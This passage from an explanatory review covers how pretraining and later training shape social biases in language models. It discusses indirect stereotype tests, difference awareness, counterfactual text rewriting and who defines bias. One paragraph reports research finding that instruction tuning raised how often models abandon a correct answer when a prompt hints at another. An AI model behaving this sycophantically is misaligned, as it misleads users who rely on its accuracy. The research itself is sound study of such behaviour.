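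The team also tested other kinds of bias with questions about people. The correlation between a model's bias before and after prompting was at least 0.98 for age but fell as low as 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The near-perfect correlations for gender and occupation may therefore not hold for every group.

### Stereotypes in indirect tests

Chat training has a clearer effect on what models say when someone asks about a stereotype directly. GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked enough information on 98% of the ambiguous questions in one standard bias test. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a less direct test on GPT-4 and seven other chat models. They gave each model a list of words and had it write one of two names or group labels beside each word. If $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the labels, and $X_a$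 and $X_b$ are the words that stereotypes link to them, the score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a, X_a)}{N(s_a, X_a) + N(s_a, X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b, X_b)}{N(s_b, X_a) + N(s_b, X_b)} - 1$$

where *N* counts how often the model pairs a label with words from a set. In one example, GPT-4 put "girl" beside seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" beside seven others, five of them in science or mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. An even split would score 0, and a perfectly stereotyped one would score 1.

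Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found associations that matched 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They also had the models make related decisions. GPT-4, for example, tended to suggest that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. When GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, a one-point rise in the association score went with 2.68 times the odds of a discriminatory decision, but its own word list may have influenced the decision.

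The decisions also required the model to choose between two people. When the researchers asked about one person at a time, GPT-4's decisions were less biased. That fits Abdullah X's later finding that chat models with strong associations about surnames scored otherwise identical applicants almost equally.

Bai and colleagues tested only finished chat models, so they couldn't tell whether chat training had left the associations in place or strengthened them. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3 70B. Its direct prompts asked how far the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Its indirect prompts asked the model to pair the words itself. The table gives the percentage of responses that linked "black" to something negative, to guilt or to weapons.

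| Prompt | Pretrained | Chat | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Indirect | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Chat training greatly reduced bias in direct answers but increased it in the indirect test. But when the indirect prompts used names like DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the chat model gave the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the chat model treats "black" and "white" in a word list as colours. Its training to avoid racial stereotypes then has no effect, because nothing marks the task as one about race. To test this, they took the model's internal vectors for the two words and inserted them into a new prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They calculated

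$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{colour}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

where each Δ is the change in the probability of that answer. Vectors from the chat model's word-pairing prompts scored 0.188, almost the same as vectors from prompts that said outright that the words were colours (0.189). Vectors for the names scored −0.345, which indicates race. In the pretrained model, the word-pairing prompts scored −0.022, so neither meaning dominated.

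After the chat model was fine-tuned on 431 examples in which an ambiguous "black" or "white" refers to race, stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. Bias in direct answers also fell, but some versions of the model now failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time.

The fine-tuning result supports the proposed mechanism, but Sun and colleagues ran this experiment on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. The chat version of that model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct prompts, so it had not learned to reject stereotypes as reliably as the larger model. Some of the pairings may also reflect ordinary uses of colour words rather than racial bias, since English uses "black" for many bad things that have nothing to do with people, such as a black mood. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial.

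The gap between direct and indirect tests resembles what Gonen and Goldberg found in word vectors, where debiasing lowered direct bias but left stereotyped words clustered together. There is little evidence that the two have the same cause. The clusters in the vectors were left over from the original training, whereas indirect bias in Llama 3 grew during chat training. Bai and colleagues did find that GPT-4's word pairings correlated with a WEAT-style score at 0.72 across stereotypes. But they had no access to GPT-4's own vectors, so they used those of two other OpenAI models, and the correlation across individual prompts was only 0.36.

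Newer chat models often write out intermediate reasoning before answering, which can change the result. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-pairing test for 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
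| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning cut the bias by about two thirds in the OpenAI and Anthropic models and made no significant difference in the other two. The OpenAI figures compare two separate models, so reasoning may not be the only cause there. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words such as "cause", which writers tend to use near bad things, and "restore", which they tend to use near good things. Reasoning didn't weaken those associations in any model. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values from later training, which cover social stereotypes but not ordinary word associations. If so, the stereotyped associations may still be present in the model and could return when it answers without reasoning. All four developers have since released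 newer models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

### Evidence that later training matters more

Some tendencies appear almost entirely after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* tests whether models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at another. Pretrained models almost never did, but in OLMo 2 the rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during instruction tuning. This tendency isn't a social bias, and the low starting rate is hard to interpret because it may only show that pretrained models don't use the hints. Pretraining might still have created the tendency, as Itzhak and colleagues argue it did for belief bias. Only an experiment that swaps the instruction data could test this.

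*Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that age bias in OLMo models' hiring decisions worsened significantly during instruction tuning and hardly changed in the later stages. Instruction tuning also made the model better at the task by giving applicants' qualifications more influence on its decisions. The paper warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single model.

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can form new social biases even after training has finished, while they make decisions. For instance, a model that assigns jobs might keep choosing people from a group whose first few members happened to do well. Cleaner pretraining text or better chat training would not remove the cause.

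The argument for correcting bias in pretraining is that every model built on the pretrained one would benefit. If later training determines how a chat model behaves, developers can correct bias there at far lower cost, but they also have to test for it after every stage. For example, OLMo 3's stories shifted towards women during chat training, and those of a perfectly balanced pretrained model might have shifted too. The results for gender and occupation suggest that pretraining largely determines how occupations rank from most male to most female, while later training can shift the overall balance between men and women and change the answers to direct questions.

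Yahia and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. They followed models through standard chat training, and a bias that survives it might not survive training designed to remove it. Sun and colleagues, for example, greatly reduced an indirect bias with only 431 examples by making the model more aware of race. This resembles the finding that some toxic text in pretraining can make toxicity easier to correct later. None of these studies put a debiased pretrained model through chat training, so what debiasing during pretraining would add is still unknown.

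## Should a model be kept from learning social stereotypes at all?

Some researchers would object to training-time debiasing even if it worked perfectly and a model never learned to link nursing with women. Without that link, the model might fail to recognise a stereotype or notice when a difference between groups matters. Critics also object to the false statements in rewritten training text, the power developers gain to define bias for everyone else, and the cost.

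### The case for acting during training

Gonen and Goldberg call removing bias during training "the right approach", though they don't argue for this separately. One reason may be that, in their experiments, altering finished vectors left the stereotyped words clustered together. But GN-GloVe, which trains from scratch, left similar traces, so acting early isn't enough. The real advantage of acting early is that a developer can edit the text to change how often "handsome" appears near "engineer". A post-hoc method has to work with whatever the model has already learned from seeing those words together.

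Editing text also requires fewer assumptions about how a model stores bias, which is why Hall Maudslay and colleagues prefer it. Swapping "he" and "she" works the same way whether or not the bias would have formed along a line that projection could remove.

Editing relies on other assumptions, though. Someone has to choose the words that mark a group, and plain swapping assumes that men and women should appear equally often in every context. A developer might prefer "nurse" to reflect the actual share of women in the job, and equal numbers would be wrong for "pope".

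Webster and colleagues' work suggests a practical benefit of treating a model once and using it for many tasks. So far, that benefit has survived fine-tuning on some tasks and nearly vanished on others. A single treated model also applies one definition of bias to uses that need different ones. A program that sorts CVs should ignore gender, but one that works out whom "she" refers to needs to use it. A historian studying how newspapers wrote about women needs the stereotypes.

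### Awareness instead of blindness

Caliskan and colleagues separate what a system has learned from what it does. They write that bias in machine learning means prior information, which any system needs to act intelligently. They call a bias "stereotyped" when it comes from parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and they use "prejudiced" only for actions that rely on such a bias.

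Some of the associations that word embeddings learn are accurate. For 50 first names that both men and women have, the strength of each name's association with women in GloVe correlated at 0.84 with the share of women among people with that name in the 1990 US census. A method that erased every gender association would erase this knowledge too.

They therefore recommend specifying acceptable behaviour explicitly instead of relying on the learned associations to be harmless. One way is to impose a mathematical fairness condition on a system's decisions. Another is to build the system with one part that learns from data and another that contains rules of conduct. Bryson (2016), a co-author of the study, makes a similar point about children. Children may pick up bias as they learn a language, but adults can also tell them to consider every person equally important. Narayanan, the third author,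 told Princeton Engineering that "we should treat biases as part of the language" and decide explicitly which ones are acceptable.

The trouble with this approach is that a rule has to cover every way an association can affect a decision, which wouldn't be necessary if the model had never learned the association. Llama 3's chat training taught it to reject racial stereotypes in direct questions, but the model still produced them when it paired words. A CV program can follow a rule against using gender and still favour words that are more common in men's CVs. Gonen and Goldberg think discrimination is more likely to arise this way than through words like "he" and "she".

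In medicine, ignoring a patient's sex can clearly do harm. By the World Health Organization's thresholds, a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre counts as anaemia in a man but not in a woman who isn't pregnant, so a program that ignored sex would misdiagnose one of them. Race can matter too, even when the aim is equal treatment. Zink and colleagues (2024) found that adjusting clinical algorithms for race can help correct for racial disparities in the quality of patients' data.

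However, the medical argument is about facts, not stereotypes. A program can use different thresholds for men and women without associating nurses with women. In principle, a developer could remove the stereotype and keep the medical fact, but current methods are imprecise. Rebecca Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting behind FairBERTa weakens harmless associations as well as harmful ones. They chose to weaken all of them because deciding which ones are harmful is often subjective.

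### Difference awareness

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, developed the argument against blindness into a set of tests. They point out that "discriminate" can mean to tell groups apart or to treat them unjustly, and argue that fairness research often confuses the two. Their examples include the pictures of racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini produced and a Claude model's statement that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women.

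Researchers reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating groups identically. They then wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets test facts, such as which religious group's members had the stronger case for asylum in a given year. The other four involve values. One question describes two men at a lawyer's office, one with a briefcase and one in a wheelchair, and asks which assumption would be more harmful, that the first man had not understood the discussion or that the second had not. The intended answer is the assumption about the man in the wheelchair, because it matches a stereotype.

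Let *c* be the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and *w* the number of times the model wrongly picks one group when it should treat them alike. The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{c}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{c}{c + w}$$

A model that gives 600 correct answers of the first kind and makes 200 errors of the second kind scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. A model that always answers "both the same" scores 0 for difference awareness. One that always picks a group could score 1, but its contextual awareness would be at most 0.5, so the two scores have to be read together.

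Angelina Wang and colleagues tested ten chat models. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on existing fairness benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

The researchers gave three of the larger models four kinds of debiasing prompt, including a request to avoid stereotypes, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. After such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so the models also treated groups differently when they shouldn't have.

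All of these models had finished training, so the experiments show the effect of blind instructions, not of blind pretraining text. But swapped text could easily cause the same problem. The US military draft has applied only to men. Two-sided CDA would pair "Men must register for the draft" with the same sentence about women and train the model on both, with nothing to indicate which is true. It would do the same to a statement that most secretaries are women. It would also make a program worse at finding stereotypes in other people's writing, because the program can't recognise a stereotype it hasn't learned.

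A debiased model could look up some of this information. For questions of fact, Angelina Wang and colleagues suggest retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model. That would work for the draft, but it would help less with the question about the wheelchair, which depends on a general understanding of how people have treated a group.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models understand when group differences matter but tend not to use that understanding. They think a model that must notice a difference and decide what follows from it in one step takes the shortcut of treating everyone equally. They therefore split the task into two questions, first whether group membership should matter in this case and then what the answer is. They compared this approach with four single-step methods on ten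 models and four test sets about values. It gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and test set.

They also searched seven of the models for the neurons (individual units of the network) that responded most strongly to an instruction to treat groups differently. Switching these off lowered difference awareness by 17% on average, a much larger effect than switching off the same number of random neurons. Without any instruction, six of the seven models leaned towards equal treatment in more than 70% of cases.

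The two-step method seems unlikely to teach models when groups really differ. Half of the questions called for treating groups differently, but in the first step Llama 3 8B labelled at least 98.9% of the questions in every set that way. Labelling nearly every question this way could raise difference awareness scores without improving the model's judgement. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' first answers with correct or deliberately wrong ones, the final answers hardly changed in two of the four sets.

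If Zhang and colleagues are right that the knowledge is already there, developers could keep it in pretraining and later teach the model how to use it. Sun and colleagues reduced a racial bias in Llama 3 by making the model more aware of race, which fits this approach. A model pretrained on swapped text might lack that knowledge.

The tests also have limits. Half of the sets are explicitly about the United States, and the other half probably reflect Western values. Some of the intended answers are politically contested. One set assumes that employers should make a special effort to recruit members of underrepresented groups, so a model could get a low score because its developers disagree with that policy. Angelina Wang and colleagues recommend that users pick the sets whose values suit their purpose, and advise against averaging scores across sets.

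### Does a separate gender number solve the problem?

GN-GloVe looks like a good compromise between awareness and blindness because it puts gender in one number of each word's vector, which medical software can keep and a recruiter's software can drop.

The first difficulty is that the separation is incomplete. Even if the recruiter's program drops the number, which words are stereotypically male or female can still be inferred from the remaining numbers. The medical program, which keeps the number, gets stereotypes along with facts, because the number also separates "housekeeper" from "doctor".

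A better algorithm might fix both of these faults, but a single number would still be too simple. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If *g* is the gender number and $w^{(a)}$ the rest of the vector, it computes

$$\text{score} = u \cdot w^{(a)} + b\,g$$

where *u* and *b* are weights that the classifier learns. Changing the gender from female to male shifts the score by the same amount whatever the rest of the vector contains. A diagnosis of anaemia needs something different, because sex matters for a haemoglobin level of 12.5 but not for one of 9, which is too low for anyone. A more complex network can learn such combinations, but only from its own training data. The gender number tells it which words are male or female, not when the difference matters.

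GN-GloVe is even less able to answer the wheelchair question, which requires information about the stereotypes people hold about a group. Its penalties are meant to remove that kind of association from neutral words. Other groups would also need their own numbers in the word vectors. Race and religion have more than two categories, and even for gender, a scale from male to female has no clear place for people who are neither.

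Labelling is a more promising way to control how a language model uses its knowledge of stereotypes. A developer could mark stereotyped passages in the corpus, as other researchers have marked toxic ones. The model would still learn what the stereotypes are, and the developer could then discourage it from repeating them. But a classifier would first have to find the stereotypes, which is much harder than finding insults. The labelling experiments also measured toxicity and harmful requests, not stereotypes.

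### False statements in rewritten text

FairBERTa's rewriting model turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a "King Victor" who never existed. In the original, social convention required Victoria, as an unmarried young woman, to live with her mother despite their disagreements. In the new version, the same convention applies to an unmarried young man. This removes a fact about how society restricted women, which a model would need in order to understand sexism in the period.

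How much true information stays in the training data depends on the method. Two-sided CDA keeps every original sentence but adds a contradictory copy. CDS replaces the original text in half of the documents. FairBERTa's method takes every snippet that mentions a person or group, changes one of them, and doesn't keep the original.

Rebecca Qian and colleagues argue that research doesn't have to reproduce the world exactly as it is, and that a corpus could even describe a past in which the first person on the moon was non-binary. But they warn against using the method for tasks such as detecting misinformation, where names and genders have to be correct.

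That warning is harder to follow when the rewritten text is for pretraining, because the developer doesn't know what people will use the model for. Many people now ask chat models about history and current affairs. FairBERTa did well on language-understanding tasks, but those tasks supply the text that the model has to judge, so a model could do well on them and still get facts wrong, such as who ruled Britain.

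Rebecca Qian and colleagues suggest a program that recognises well-known people and leaves references to them unchanged. Lu and colleagues' grammar rule for counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) already does this for named people, but it also removes much less of the bias. Developers therefore have to choose between keeping more facts and removing more of the stereotype.

Some swaps are hard to classify as true or false. When the crowd workers who wrote training examples for Rebecca Qian and colleagues changed a person's gender, they left body parts unchanged, so a sentence could describe a man with a uterus. Other researchers treat such sentences as mistakes, but Qian and colleagues kept them on purpose so that the data would include transgender people.

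### Associations that do not come from gender

Some links between stereotypically male words are not themselves stereotypes. Hall Maudslay and colleagues would leave "car" near "engineer", for instance, because gender may have little to do with that link.

Counting sentences about men and women separately can help show whether a word association comes from a surplus of men in the text. This follows the reasoning behind George and colleagues' BIRM method. Suppose a text has 80 sentences about male engineers and 20 about female ones. "Car" appears in 24 of the first group and 6 of the second, or 30% of each. Balancing the two groups would leave the figure at 30%, so the surplus of men didn't cause this association. "Handsome" appears in 8 of the sentences about men (10%) and 1 of those about women (5%), or 9% overall. With equal numbers of men and women, it would appear in 7.5%, so the surplus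 of men accounts for 1.5 percentage points.

Real counts are harder to interpret. If "car" appeared in 35% of the sentences about men and 20% of those about women, a reader couldn't tell from the text alone whether the gap reflected a stereotype among writers or the fact that more of the men worked for car makers.

An association can do harm even if its cause is innocent. If a company mostly hired men in the past, and men mentioned cars in their CVs more often than women did, a program that learns from those decisions may favour CVs that mention cars, even for jobs that have nothing to do with them. It makes more sense to check and correct the hiring program than to weaken the link between "engineer" and "car" in the word vectors, because that link is accurate and other programs may need it.

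### Who decides what counts as bias

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language systems, 54 of which dealt with word embeddings or similar vectors. It sorted each paper by the harm cited as its motivation and the harm its technique measured or reduced. Allocational harms are unfair decisions about things such as jobs or loans. Representational harms include stereotypes, insults and systems that work worse for some groups. The table leaves out 20 surveys and similar papers, and some papers appear in several rows.

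| Harm | Papers that give it as a motivation | Papers with a technique that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes about a group | 50 | 58 |
| Other harms of representation | 52 | 43 |
| Doubtful links between a system's output and a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Unfair allocation | 30 | 4 |
| No clear harm stated | 23 | 0 |

Thirty papers in Blodgett and colleagues' survey mentioned unfair allocation, but only four had a technique for measuring or reducing it. Papers on word vectors were especially likely to cite harm that might occur later, such as in CV screening, as a reason for their work without measuring that harm. Blodgett and colleagues give an example of vague reasoning from Brunet and colleagues, who warn that embeddings could spread "problematic biases". The warning doesn't explain what those biases are or whom they would hurt.

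"Language (Technology) is Power" (Blodgett et al., 2020) recommends that researchers state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and that they work with the people affected. It also recommends treating stereotyping as a harm in its own right. This last recommendation supports training-time debiasing for models that write stories or translate, because readers see the stereotypes directly. The argument is weaker for word vectors inside a classifier, because nobody reads the vectors. The developer still has to show that changing them makes the classifier's decisions fairer.

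The review covers papers from before May 2020, so it leaves out most of the experiments on pretraining. Some of those experiments measured decisions, such as the classification of biographies. But many still report only a lower score on StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs, which leaves Blodgett and colleagues' questions unanswered.

Bryson asks who should have the authority to choose the new associations. People pick up language from what they read, so a system that writes differently could gradually change how they speak and even think. In the past, language changed mostly through fashion and necessity, and sometimes through influential editors or bodies such as the Académie française. She asks whether technology companies should now set the norms, and whether the law should regulate them. She would rather use AI to measure bias and let people decide what to change.

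Leaving the text unedited isn't neutral either, because developers still decide which websites to include and which pages to filter out, and the corpus gives more weight to the groups that wrote most of it. Bryson's concern therefore applies to ordinary pretraining too, and the remedy in both cases is for developers to publish what they did. A published list of swapped words, for example, at least gives critics specific choices to dispute.

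Such choices have so far been narrow. Most experiments swap male and female words in English. FairBERTa's method also covers race and age, but it relies on US census categories, which count people of Arab descent as white. It groups non-binary people with people whose gender is unspecified, because English uses "they" for both. Few of the texts describe people by several characteristics at once, so the method reveals little about biases specific to, for example, older Black women. A developer who applied American assumptions about gender or race to text from another country could introduce errors without reducing any bias that matters there.

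Treating groups as interchangeable can also conflict with some definitions of hate speech, which cover only attacks on minoritised groups. Under these definitions, a hateful comment about women may no longer count as hate speech once a program changes "women" to "men", yet the altered copy keeps the label. Rebecca Qian and colleagues also cite Sen and colleagues (2022), who found that BERT models trained on counterfactual examples of hate speech wrongly flagged harmless mentions of identity groups more often.

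### The cost of retraining

Gandhi and colleagues, who developed RobustDebias, object that debiasing during pretraining "is not scalable for large models". Their objection doesn't apply to most of the earlier methods they describe. Of the four that look for bias in particular directions of the vectors, only GN-GloVe changes the original training. The other three alter finished vectors, which takes little computation.

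The objection does apply to methods like FairBERTa's. Rebecca Qian and colleagues trained FairBERTa for 500,000 steps on 256 graphics processors, even though it is a small model by current standards. A developer who already has a good model would have to train it again from the start to debias it this way.

A developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway pays only for the changes. Swapping words from a list costs very little, and CDS doesn't even lengthen the text. Using a model to rewrite the text costs more, but the relative cost falls as the new model gets larger. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and running a finished model takes about two. FairBERTa's rewriting model has 406 million weights. If the new model has 7 billion weights and trains once on the text, rewriting all of that text adds about

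$$\frac{2 \times 0.406}{6 \times 7} \approx 2\%$$

to the computation. The real figure would be higher, because models use processors less efficiently when they write text one token at a time. Rebecca Qian and colleagues had to take speed into account when they chose their rewriting model. An alternative called T5 did slightly better on some measures of quality, but it was 16 times slower. Even so, rewriting is unlikely to be the main expense for a large model.

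Finding out whether a method works takes much more computing time, because results vary between training runs. Training five models on ordinary text and five on altered text would take over 5,000 GPU-hours for a model like BERT, and each further definition of bias would add 2,500. With the small models that Trhlik and colleagues used, those ten runs would take just over 300 hours, but the results might not hold for larger models.

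Mistakes in the training text are also expensive to correct. If a swapped corpus has taught a model that women must register for the draft, the developer may have to repeat part or all of the pretraining, whereas a developer whose post-hoc method removes something useful can go back to the original vectors and try again the same day. Changing the text only near the end of pretraining, as Biderman and colleagues did with Pythia, reduces how much must be repeated, because the developer can return to an unaltered checkpoint.
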